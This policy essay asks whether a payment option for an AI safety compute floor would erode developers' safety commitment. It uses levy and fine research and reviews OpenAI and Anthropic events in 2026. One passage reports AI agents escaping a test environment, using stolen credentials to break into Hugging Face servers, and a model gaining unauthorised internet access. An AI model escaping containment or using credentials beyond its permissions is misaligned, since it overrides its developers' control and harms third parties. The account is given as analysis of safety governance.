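Germany requires employers with at least 60 staff to fill 5 percent of their posts with severely disabled workers. Those with 20 to 39 staff must employ one, and those with 40 to 59 must employ two. Employers that fall short pay a levy. *To Include or Not to Include?* (Hiesinger, 2022) gives the rates at that time as €140, €245 or €360 a month, with higher rates for employers further from the target. In 2011, 60.1 percent of covered employers had to pay, and about a quarter employed no severely disabled workers. Hiesinger reports that these shares have hardly changed since. The levy raised almost €696 million in 2019.

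Legally, a German employer that pays is still bound by its duty. The authorities can add a fine of up to €10,000 if the employer is to blame for the shortfall, but they imposed only two such fines in 2010. Employers therefore face something much closer to a price than the sanction the law describes. The same could happen with a safety floor. Even if a government insisted that payment was no substitute for safety work, developers would soon notice if nothing happened to those that only paid.

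Austria's rule is simpler. A firm must employ one registered disabled worker for every 25 non-disabled workers or pay a levy, which rose from €150 a month in early 2001 to €206 in 2006. The state spends the money on subsidies for firms that do employ disabled people. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2009), in *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?*, compared firms just below the threshold with firms just above it. A firm with 24 non-disabled workers owes nothing, while a very similar firm with 25 must hire or pay. Larger firms employ more disabled workers anyway, so the researchers had to separate a jump at 25 from the gradual rise with size. In its basic form, their equation is

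*Y* = *α*₀ + *α*₁*D* + *β*₀(*S* − 25) + *β*₁*D*(*S* − 25)

*Y* is the number of disabled workers, *S* is the number of non-disabled workers, and *D* is 1 for firms at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The two *β* terms allow employment to rise with size at different rates below and above the threshold. *α*₁ is the jump at the threshold, which is the effect of the rule on a firm of exactly 25.

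In their working paper, Lalive and colleagues estimated the jump at 0.052 workers, or about one extra disabled worker for every 20 firms, using records of 25,687 firms over 30 months from January 1999. This was an increase of a fifth over the average for firms of around this size. Allowing for a curved trend reduced the estimate to 0.035, or 12 percent. The published version, *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?* (Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller, 2013), reports about 0.04, also 12 percent. The working paper found little sign that firms stayed small to escape the rule. According to Hiesinger, the published article found that some did, but that the levy still increased employment after allowing for them.

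The increase was real but small compared with the requirement. Firms with 25 non-disabled workers needed one disabled worker each and had 0.35 on average, so at least 65 percent of them had none and owed the levy. Some of these firms were willing to hire, but registered disabled people made up only 2 percent of Austria's workforce, half of what full compliance would have required. Many firms therefore had to pay whether or not they wanted to hire. If a safety floor rose faster than the supply of safety researchers, payments would similarly be a poor measure of developers' reluctance to do safety work.

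About half of the extra workers were already at the firm when they registered as disabled, 42 percent were with another employer, and only 8 percent were out of work. Keeping an employee who becomes disabled is a benefit, and the researchers count it as one. But a developer could raise its internal share in similar ways, by counting more of its existing work as safety research or by hiring safety staff from its rivals. Its share would then rise by more than the total amount of safety work did.

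Firms responded more when the levy was larger relative to wages. In the quarter of firms with the lowest pay, it equalled 12.9 percent of a typical wage, and the jump was 0.089 workers. In the best-paying quarter, it equalled 5.5 percent, and the jump was about 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero. AI developers pay very high salaries, so a fixed sum for each missing researcher might have almost no effect. The AI Futures donation route avoids this problem because developers would give up compute itself, which is a bigger loss when compute is more valuable.

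Hiesinger found a larger response in Germany, where firms that reached 40 employees had to employ a second disabled worker. Firms just above the line employed 0.388 more disabled workers than those just below. Part of this gap is misleading, because some firms that did not want to hire disabled workers kept their headcount under 40. They could do so by giving existing staff longer hours or using workers the law does not count. This was most common among firms with no disabled workers, which faced the steepest increase in the levy. The effect remained positive after Hiesinger allowed for this avoidance.

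### Whether organisations have motivation to lose

A municipality or a company cannot feel guilty about a missed duty, so a charge can weaken its motivation only through the people who make its decisions, the routines they follow, or its relations with other organisations. Some evidence suggests that these things affect what organisations do even when they have a financial incentive to act differently. *When Health Trumps Money* (2023) found no evidence that Oslo gave nursing-home places to the people whose income made them most profitable for the care provider, and need seemed to be the main factor. One municipal official told La Rocca and Hoholm that the hospital fee played no part in decisions about patients.

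The size of the Norwegian fee is only weak evidence for the same point, because the available cost figures are probably averages. A regional health official put ordinary municipal care at NOK 8,000 to 9,000 a day, when the fee was about NOK 4,500. If every patient cost that much, a municipality that cared only about money would have left them all in hospital. Taking a patient home would imply that doing so was worth at least another NOK 3,500 a day to the municipality, out of duty, professional pride or fear of criticism. But a municipality that already has an empty bed and a nurse on duty spends much less on one more patient, and may save money by avoiding the fee.

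Some municipalities preferred to pay, and not always for selfish reasons. A hospital employee said that when local services were full, paying the fee was cheaper than buying a place elsewhere, so payment simply replaced arranging care. But an official in one municipality said that "we rather prefer to pay for extra days at the hospital" when it was unsure that it could look after a patient properly, which shows concern for the patient. Similarly, an AI developer might fund outside researchers because they are better at a particular task, and its payment records would look the same as those of a developer that had lost interest in safety.

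An official who decides to pay also differs from a parent in Haifa because the money is not hers. She gives up nothing herself, so paying should do less to make her feel that she has settled a debt. The charge should also affect her less, unless someone holds her to a budget. But charging for delays gives finance managers a reason to weigh in on a decision that care staff used to make among themselves. An employee at the hospital worried that money might now come before the patient.

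The clearest damage may have been to relations between organisations. La Rocca and Hoholm conclude that the fee created tension between the hospital and the municipalities. Staff kept written messages as evidence for disputes, and one described checking whether a discharge notice had arrived after 2.30 pm, because the municipality owed nothing for that day if it had. However, a national evaluation cited in *From hospitals to nursing homes* found that the reform had little effect on how municipal services saw their collaboration with hospitals. The interviews come from one hospital's area, began almost two years after the reform, and relied on the hospital's own list of contacts, so they cannot show how much relations had changed.

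It is harder to tell how much motivation a levy could weaken in private firms. Austrian firms with 24 non-disabled workers employed 0.3 disabled workers on average, although the law did not require them to employ any. Some managers may have felt an obligation, particularly to colleagues who became ill. Others may just have found good workers, and a levy would give them no reason to value those workers less.

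### Substitution or lost motivation

Payment figures alone cannot show whether the levy weakened employers' commitment. Sixty percent of German employers pay it, but this could be because they never cared about hiring disabled people, because they cared but could not find candidates, or because the levy convinced them that money was enough. The threshold studies provide better evidence because they estimate what firms would have done without the extra obligation. They find that the obligation raises employment of disabled people, so any loss of motivation at the threshold was smaller than the effect of the levy.

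The best-paying Austrian firms provide a slightly stronger test. Crowding out should be easiest to see where the price is too low to matter much, because little would offset a loss of motivation. Those firms did not employ fewer disabled people when they crossed the threshold, which counts modestly against crowding out. But the comparison would miss any change that affected all firms alike. The levy had existed for decades, and a manager with 24 workers also knew that the law put a price on not hiring disabled people. If that knowledge had weakened the sense of obligation everywhere, firms on both sides of the threshold would have employed fewer disabled people, and the jump would look the same.

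These studies also don't make the comparison that matters most for a payment option, which is between a quota with a levy and a quota that firms can meet only by hiring. Austrian firms below the threshold had no quota, and those above it had a quota with a levy. The results suggest that a minimum safety requirement with a payment option would produce more internal safety work than no requirement, at least if the payment were large relative to the cost of the work. They do not show how much less it would produce than a requirement without the option.

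Three kinds of behaviour would be evidence that a charge had weakened an organisation's motivation. The organisation might do less of the required work than before the charge existed, as Holmås and colleagues found. It might stay below its old level after the charge ended, although the financial reason for the change had gone. Or it might neglect related duties that the charge did not cover, even where this saved no money or effort. Neglect that does save money or effort is weaker evidence, because an organisation may simply be trying to avoid the charge. One hospital employee suspected that a municipality with no free nursing-home place would sometimes send a patient home with visiting carers to avoid the fee. That patient would be recorded as collected on time, and the municipality's motives need not have changed.

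## Safety commitment inside AI developers in 2026

A payment option can only displace motivation that already exists, so the danger depends on how committed AI developers are now and what keeps them committed.

A company may do safety work that earns no revenue because its employees believe in the work, because its leaders have adopted policies that require it, or because outsiders such as governments, customers and investors may punish the company for neglecting it. Employees' convictions are the closest of the three to intrinsic motivation. Policies may reflect the leaders' own convictions or only their judgment of the company's interests, and outside pressure is an ordinary incentive. Events at OpenAI and Anthropic involve all three, often at once.

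### The superalignment pledge

In 2023 OpenAI set itself something close to a safety floor. It created a "superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to make superintelligent AI safe. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI also promised 20 percent of its computing resources to this work. According to Gan, the promise covered only the compute that the company had secured by 2023. In that case, if OpenAI's stock of chips grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. The AI Futures Project's suggested floor of 25 percent would instead grow with the company.

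The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. Leike wrote that it had been "struggling for compute" and complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. Fortune (2024) also named eight more of OpenAI's long-term safety researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, said that resignations had decimated the group. Later that year OpenAI also disbanded its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

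OpenAI's public promise of compute, with no auditor and no penalty, gave Leike's team little protection once the team's leaders had fallen out with the company's. Lawfare concludes that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The same events would follow if the company's leaders still worried about catastrophe but disagreed with Leike about how to prevent it, or how soon.

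OpenAI's internal commitment to safety weakened in 2024, when it had no option to pay instead of doing safety work. Crowding out would therefore be hard to measure. If a government introduced a payment option and a safety team then shrank, the option might not have been the cause.

Leike and Schulman left OpenAI but still work at AI developers, Leike at Anthropic and Schulman as chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Both signed the employees' letter of July 2026, so they still seem committed to safety.

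### What employees say

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies. They warn that developers may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They want the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, not to impose one now.

Signing the letter required little of the signatories. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, so many of the employees who signed were agreeing with their own bosses, and nobody had to change anything at work afterwards. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern is widespread, from junior staff to the top, but poor evidence of how much people would give up to act on that concern.

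The signatories say each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration," which helps explain why so much concern may change so little. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, adds in a personal comment that nobody is willing to stop alone. Schulman is a little more hopeful and would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The pressure they describe is the argument for a safety floor, which would apply to them.

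*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that by November many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back.

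The two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and alarmed employees have more reason than others to talk to a reporter, so the news report cannot show what share of employees hold these views. It does show that the debate inside the companies has shifted from how much to spend on safety research to whether to release particular models, and a larger research budget would not satisfy employees who lose that debate.

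### Pauses and new rules at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that on 18 August the company paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety. Axios described it as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

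OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, gives a second reason besides the Hugging Face break-in. Early evidence suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging how dangerous a model is. The company promised more secure research environments, more alignment research, and wider monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

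A longer pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. At about the same time, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its own safety tests, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by December.

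These decisions are stronger evidence than a signature because they delayed the company's work while its rivals were free to continue. A developer that always put competition first probably wouldn't have stopped training twice in two months. But the two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and both followed containment failures that OpenAI needed to fix anyway. A company that felt no duty and feared only lawsuits and embarrassment might have done the same. The record doesn't show whether duty or fear led to the pauses, and the leaders may have had both motives.

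OpenAI's written policies became stricter over the same months. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

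Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several changes as already in force. Frontier training runs have no live access to the internet. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company has introduced safety cases. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

Unlike convictions, procedures like these can outlast the people who wrote them. They also depend less on how anyone feels about safety, so a payment option would erode them less. But someone still has to insist on them when a launch is running late, and the leaders who tightened the rules in a few weeks could loosen them just as quickly. OpenAI has already disbanded a team to which it had publicly promised compute.

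David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He thought the company's safety procedures were not enough. In October he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes his central charge, that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" it fails to take the care he thinks necessary. OpenAI relies on "iterative deployment", releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson argued that this had become too dangerous. He wanted the layered backups and slow planning of a nuclear plant, where no single mistake can cause a disaster.

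OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI has paused, as it said it does, but this doesn't really address Robinson's criticism, since stopping after an escape is itself a form of trial and error.

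Robinson described his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. In his account, they care about safety but the pace of launches overrides their convictions, which is a failure of safety culture rather than of motivation. He may be wrong about how common the problem is, since a disillusioned employee sees only one part of a company and contented people rarely publish essays about it. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes online commenters who suggested that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how much stock they have sold. They are partly right, because a wealthy person's resignation is weaker evidence of sacrifice, but wealth does not make the criticism less accurate.

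### The October dismissals

In the same week, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had done work closely related to the problems that led to the pauses. Korbak and Balesni took part in the Hugging Face investigation and studied how to keep a model's chain of thought readable enough to monitor. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing", later used in the July letter.

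OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not publicly say what the information was.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which gives a separate account of each case. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He says the internal rules for the investigation were still being developed and he tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni was negotiating with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable.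 He says he kept his managers informed, coordinated with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

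Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have a stake in their own version. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose whatever technical secrets they liked, but he thought the type of information mattered a great deal in judging whether dismissal was justified. Balesni went much further than the letter, writing on X that he believed the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

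The dismissals' effect on remaining staff may matter more for safety culture than whether the dismissals were justified. If behaviour that was normal in September is a reason for dismissal in October, the researchers write, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is." Similar uncertainty may have kept some Haifa parents punctual before the fine, but at OpenAI it discourages behaviour that supports safety. An engineer who is unsure whether calling an outside evaluator will get her fired may not call, however strongly she feels about safety.

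Fear among OpenAI's staff would weaken norm enforcement, the habit of holding colleagues to a shared standard even at some personal sacrifice. Staff could stop enforcing the standard while still believing in it, and outsiders would have trouble telling this from a loss of conviction. It is uncertain how far this has happened. The claim that staff are now afraid comes from three former employees, and OpenAI has good reason to protect confidential information from employees who mishandle it.

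Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to publish clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations, to stop any development that makes models harder to monitor, and to keep its promise to give outside auditors access. Meeting these requests would reduce the uncertainty.

### Growth and money at Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful comparison because if any large developer is strongly committed to safety, it should be. Its founders left OpenAI largely because they thought the leaders there didn't take safety seriously enough. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

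*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown, citing three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. It sold shares to the public in November, and on the first day of trading more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety.

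Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a body that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. This is a judgement about what Anthropic builds and is weak evidence of how its staff feel, since people can be sincerely worried about a technology and still be dangerously good at developing it. Anthropic replied that it wants a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety, and that it remains true to its original vision.

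At any company that hires quickly, growth alone could dilute the safety culture without changing anyone's mind. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of a company's first 500 employees joined because of safety, but only 20 percent of the next 4,500 did. The number of committed employees would rise from 400 to 1,300, but their share would fall from 80 to 26 percent. Most people in a meeting would then need to be persuaded of a safety objection that most would once have accepted without argument. A researcher who tracked the company before and after a payment option was introduced would see average commitment fall, and could easily attribute the decline to the payment option when hiring had caused it.

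The effect of share ownership is harder to judge. It gives staff a personal interest in growth, which could weaken their commitment to caution. But some of these employees have worried about safety for years and still do, even though their shares have become extremely valuable, so money may not easily weaken their commitment. However, the shares reward employees for the company's overall success. They don't set a price for skipping safety work, and the studies of fines suggest that what a payment means can matter as much as its size.

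### Pressure from outside

Outsiders seem to have influenced nearly every decision in this record. The Hugging Face break-in harmed another company, METR published a detailed report on it in late August, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI published its thoughts on safety cases the day before signing the White House accord with five other companies. The measures may still be sincere, but because the companies also faced outside pressure, a stricter policy is weak evidence of stronger conviction.

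Developers also face outside pressure to move quickly. Customers want better models, and Anthropic's new shareholders will want growth. The company warned them in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." This warning protects the company legally and may attract patient investors, but it does not oblige anyone to accept lower profits.

The three sources of commitment also support one another. Employees who care about safety can resign, sign letters and talk to reporters, which gives leaders who might care less a reason to take it seriously. Outside evaluators need people inside the company who will talk to them frankly. If employees cared less about safety, some of the outside pressure would weaken too, because outsiders would learn less about what was going wrong.

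### Two readings of the record

On one reading, commitment to safety inside AI developers is real but fragile. People have given up good jobs over it, OpenAI has twice stopped work on its most advanced models, and concern extends from ordinary researchers to chief executives. But much of this commitment depends on a few individuals and on unwritten habits, such as speaking freely with outside evaluators, which a handful of dismissals may be enough to weaken. If so, putting a price on safety work could seriously damage that commitment. Crowding out tends to be worst among the people who cared most, like the generous participants in Senegal, and AI safety researchers are selected for caring about safety.

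The other reading is that developers already put competition ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team within a year. More than a thousand employees have signed a statement that their companies can't slow down alone. Robinson, who worked on 12 launches, says the pace of launches overrides good intentions. If rivals already determine how much safety work a developer does, a payment would displace little voluntary effort, and the money or compute would add to the total amount of safety work. An outside nonprofit with a guaranteed share of chips might even be more secure than an internal team that has to ask for them.

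The pauses are evidence against the sceptical reading, because a company ruled by competition would have avoided them or kept them shorter, unless fear of the consequences explains them. That reading also treats commitment as a single quantity, but a safety team can lose every argument about its budget and still have members who report a problem at midnight or refuse to sign a document they think is wrong. There is also evidence against the belief that commitment is fragile. Safety researchers at these companies have lived through broken teams, dismissals and enormous financial temptation, and hundreds of them are still there and still arguing. A charge on their employer's budget may seem minor by comparison.

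Both readings could be right about different parts of a company. Competition may largely determine how much compute goes to safety, while conviction determines how honestly and stubbornly people do the work. Comparing safety's share of compute before and after a rival's major launch would test the first claim. The second would need evidence closer to what Robinson and the dismissed researchers describe, such as a record of how often staff raise objections and what happens to those who do.

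## What a payment option could do to safety teams

If a developer can meet a safety floor only through internal work, the law requires it to give its safety team a minimum share of its chips. A payment option would let the company comply by paying instead, so it could compare the costs of the two. The closest evidence on what this might do to a team comes from laboratory experiments on how incentives change the way people work together.

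### From the fee to the budget

Suppose a product manager needs more chips for a launch in March, and the only ones available belong to the safety team. Under a floor without a payment option, the company can lend them only if the safety team gets the time back before the end of the year, when the company must show that it complied. With a payment option, the company can keep lending chips and pay for the shortfall in December. Managers can then cut safety research through a series of small loans that each look reasonable, without anyone deciding to cut it.

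The bill also brings new people into the decision. A finance director may not know whether a study of deception in models is worth doing, but she can see whether it costs more than the fee. The fee therefore limits the safety team's bargaining power. If a project would cost the company $1.50 for every dollar that counts towards the floor, and the fee is $1, she has a good argument for paying. Without the law, the team would have even less bargaining power, because the company would owe nothing for cutting the team's work.

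Even the strictest floor would not guarantee the safety team's position, because it would fix how much computing power goes to safety research but not who directs it. A company could put its head of capabilities research in charge of the whole amount. If payments had to be made in computing power, as the AI Futures Project proposes, product managers would gain no chips when the company donated instead of doing the work, and the safety team would have to defend its headcount more than its computing power.

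### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has computing power worth $10 billion a year and uses 10 percent of it, or $1 billion, for internal safety work. Customers demand half of this work, so it pays for itself. The developer does the other half because its founders promised to long ago, and nobody has ever compared its cost with anything.

A new law sets a floor of 25 percent and charges $1.00 for each dollar of shortfall. Beyond the work that customers insist on, each dollar of computing power moved to internal safety work costs the company $1.20 in lost value, because the chips would have earned that much elsewhere. Commitment offsets $0.30 of this. In other words, the company's leaders would give up 30 cents to have their own staff do the work. The offset plays the same part as moral cost in the compliance model. The net cost of a dollar of internal work is

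1.20 − 0.30 = $0.90

This is less than the fee, so the company does the full 25 percent itself. The finance director can point out that paying the fee instead of doing the 20 points beyond what customers demand would save $400 million a year, but the leaders prefer to have that work done in-house, which they value at $600 million.

After several budget rounds in which managers have discussed safety work as an alternative to a fee, the offset falls to $0.10. The net cost is now

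1.20 − 0.10 = $1.10

Paying has become cheaper, and the leaders now value the in-house work at $200 million, half of what they could save by paying. They also drop the founders' promise because they think the legal minimum has replaced it. The company keeps doing the $500 million of work that its customers insist on and pays instead of doing the rest.

| | Internal work | Payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
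| Before the law | $1.0 billion (10%) | None | $1.0 billion |
| Floor without a payment option | $2.5 billion (25%) | None | $2.5 billion |
| Floor with a payment option, offset of $0.30 | $2.5 billion (25%) | None | $2.5 billion |
| Floor with a payment option, offset of $0.10 | $0.5 billion (5%) | $2.0 billion (20%) | $2.5 billion |

Total safety funding is 2.5 times its level before the law, but internal work has halved. A regulator who looked only at the total would see no difference between the last three rows.

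Whether the last row is an improvement depends on what the payments buy. If a dollar of outside research is worth *q* times as much as a dollar of internal work, the spending in the last row is worth 0.5 + 2*q* billion dollars of internal work. That is more than the $1 billion before the law whenever *q* exceeds 0.25, so the public could be better off than with no law even if the outside research were quite wasteful. But the total matches the floor without a payment option only if *q* is at least 1, so outside research would have to be as good as internal work to justify the payment option on safety grounds alone.

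The drop from 25 to 5 percent happens because every project in the example costs the same. Suppose instead that the cost of the 20 points beyond what customers demand ranges evenly from $1.00 to $1.40 per dollar. With an offset of $0.30, the company does everything that costs up to $1.30, and its internal share is 20 percent. With an offset of $0.10, it stops at $1.10, and its internal share is 10 percent, the same as before the law. Lower commitment still means less internal work, but the share no longer falls below its old level. Nobody has measured the size of the offset at a real developer, or how much a fee would reduce it.

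### Access to decisions and new recruits

A payment option could weaken a safety team without changing its formal authority. Company rules might still require a safety review before each release, but a team that lost half its computing power would run fewer experiments on a new model. It would then have less evidence for delaying the launch, and executives under pressure can overrule a worry more easily than a test result. The team might also learn about new models later, because researchers often find out what colleagues are building by working on it with them.

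Recruitment could make the change harder to reverse. People who turn down better-paid work to do safety research will probably look at how much of it a company does. If the share done internally falls while outside organisations receive $2 billion a year, many will apply to those organisations instead, and some of the existing team will follow. The company would then have fewer committed employees even if no individual cared less. These researchers may do equally good work elsewhere, which would partly offset the loss to the public, but the company would have fewer people who would notice a problem and insist on dealing with it.

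### Whether colleagues would still object

Much of a company's safety depends on its staff enforcing norms among themselves. An engineer who sees another team skip a test can say so, but she may lose time, goodwill or a promotion by doing it. Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, tested whether money makes people less willing to accept such losses.

The 136 participants at Harvard, mostly undergraduates, played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so contributors lost 0.6 tokens for each one they put in, while the other three members gained 1.2 in total. Each member therefore earned most by contributing nothing, even though the group as a whole earned most when everyone contributed all their tokens.

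After six rounds, the participants joined new groups and played six more, in which they could punish one another by assigning deduction points after seeing what the others gave. Each point cost the sender one token and the target three. In both halves, 76 of the participants also received a lottery ticket for every token they contributed. Each ticket had a 1 percent chance of winning 20 tokens, so it was worth 0.2 tokens on average. This reduced the cost of contributing a token from 0.6 to 0.4, so giving nothing was still the most profitable choice.

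| | No reward | Lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution when members could not punish | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Average contribution when members could punish | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Deduction points received by a below-average contributor | 4.34 | 2.59 |
| Increase in that person's next contribution | 3.91 | 2.02 |

The tickets raised contributions by about 70 percent when members could not punish one another. When members could punish, the tickets made almost no difference, and the small gap in the table could easily be due to chance (p = 0.86). Members punished below-average contributors about as often as before but less harshly, and the people they punished improved less.

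Fuster and Meier think the reward made contributors less angry. Without tickets, someone who gives 5 tokens ends the round 10 ahead of someone who gives 15. With tickets, the lead shrinks to 8, because the larger contributor receives ten more tickets worth 0.2 each. In general, the lead is

(1 − *r*)(*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ)

where *r* is the reward per token, *g*ᵢ is the larger contribution and *g*ⱼ the smaller. Punishment was milder from the first round (3.7 points against 6.2), before members could have learned how others would react to it. This makes it unlikely that they punished less because they had found it didn't work. The tickets may also have made contributing look less public-spirited, in which case people who gave little would have felt less ashamed. Fuster and Meier could not rule this out as a reason for the weaker response to punishment.

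They tested a reward and suggested trying a fine, which is closer to a payment option. Kube and Traxler (2010) tested a fine in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement*, with 96 students in Bonn playing almost the same game but only one round at a time. In one version, each player had a one-in-eight chance of being inspected after the others had punished her. If she had given less than the full 20 tokens, she lost 1.2 tokens for each one missing. The expected fine was therefore 0.15 tokens per missing token, too little by itself to make contributing profitable. The instructions avoided words such as "law" and "punishment", so participants may have seen the fine as close to a price.

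The fine could reduce punishment indirectly, by raising contributions, since people who contribute more are punished less. It could also make participants less willing to punish the same contributions. To separate these effects, Kube and Traxler showed each participant eleven sets of contributions, ten invented and one real, and asked how she would punish in each case without telling her which was real. Across the invented sets, participants assigned 18 percent fewer punishment points when there was a fine, but that difference could be due to chance. After the researchers allowed for how much less the other person had given, the fall was significant only at the 10 percent level.

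Contributions nevertheless rose from 11.8 tokens to 15.1, a clearly significant increase. The fine raised contributions by more than the weaker punishment lowered them. The average player earned a third more, before subtracting any cost of inspections. People did not contribute less overall in either experiment while the incentive was in force, so the two studies support a narrower worry, that money can make people less willing to confront one another without reducing how much they contribute.

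At an AI developer, the company would pay the fee. An engineer who skipped a test would lose nothing, so her colleagues would be as far behind her as before and have the same reason to be angry. She would also have no new reason to do the test. A company-level fee might therefore produce neither the milder punishment nor the higher contributions. It could still discourage objections if managers could answer that the company had already paid for its share of safety work, but neither experiment tested that excuse. Personal bonuses for meeting a safety target would be much more like the lottery tickets.

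Withdrawing a fine may do more damage than introducing it. In *The perils of government enforcement*, Romaniuc, Farrow and colleagues (2016) let players express disapproval of one another, then added a central fine and later removed it. After the removal, these players cooperated less than players who had never faced a fine. They were also less responsive to disapproval. Players who had never faced the fine gave more after receiving about 15 of a possible 30 disapproval points, while those who had faced it did not respond even to slightly more than 20. In Bonn, players who started with a fine also punished less after it was removed.

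In *The Stickiness of Norms*, Farrow and Romaniuc (2018) found the same kind of after-effect when disapproval was anonymous, but not when people cooperated to save face. Colleagues at a company usually know who has criticised them and care what others think, so the face-saving result is probably the better guide to how they would behave. If so, a government that tried a payment option and then withdrew it might do less lasting harm than the experiments with anonymous disapproval suggest.

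### Working for goodwill or for an incentive

A contract can require a safety researcher to run a test, but it can hardly specify how far she should pursue an odd result. Companies depend on goodwill for that. Gächter and colleagues measured how incentives affect this kind of voluntary effort in eight experiments with 500 students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland.

One player, the employer, offered a wage and asked for an effort between 1 and 20. The other, the worker, could accept or refuse, and after accepting could choose any effort. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35 points, and each unit after the first cost the worker 7. Under a trust contract, the worker kept the whole wage whatever effort she chose. Under an incentive contract, the employer could add a fine for falling short of the requested effort or a bonus for reaching it, each up to 80 points.

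The researchers chose these numbers so that incentives could produce only part of the possible effort. Avoiding a fine of 80 points was worth an effort of 12, which cost the worker 77, but not an effort of 13, which cost 84. Any effort above 12 depended on goodwill, which could raise the two players' combined gain from 343 points at an effort of 12 to 567 at 20.

When the incentive was large enough to enforce what the employer asked for, about three-quarters of workers' choices exactly matched the most profitable effort. Almost a fifth were the minimum, and hardly any were higher than the incentive required. Also offering a better wage did not help.

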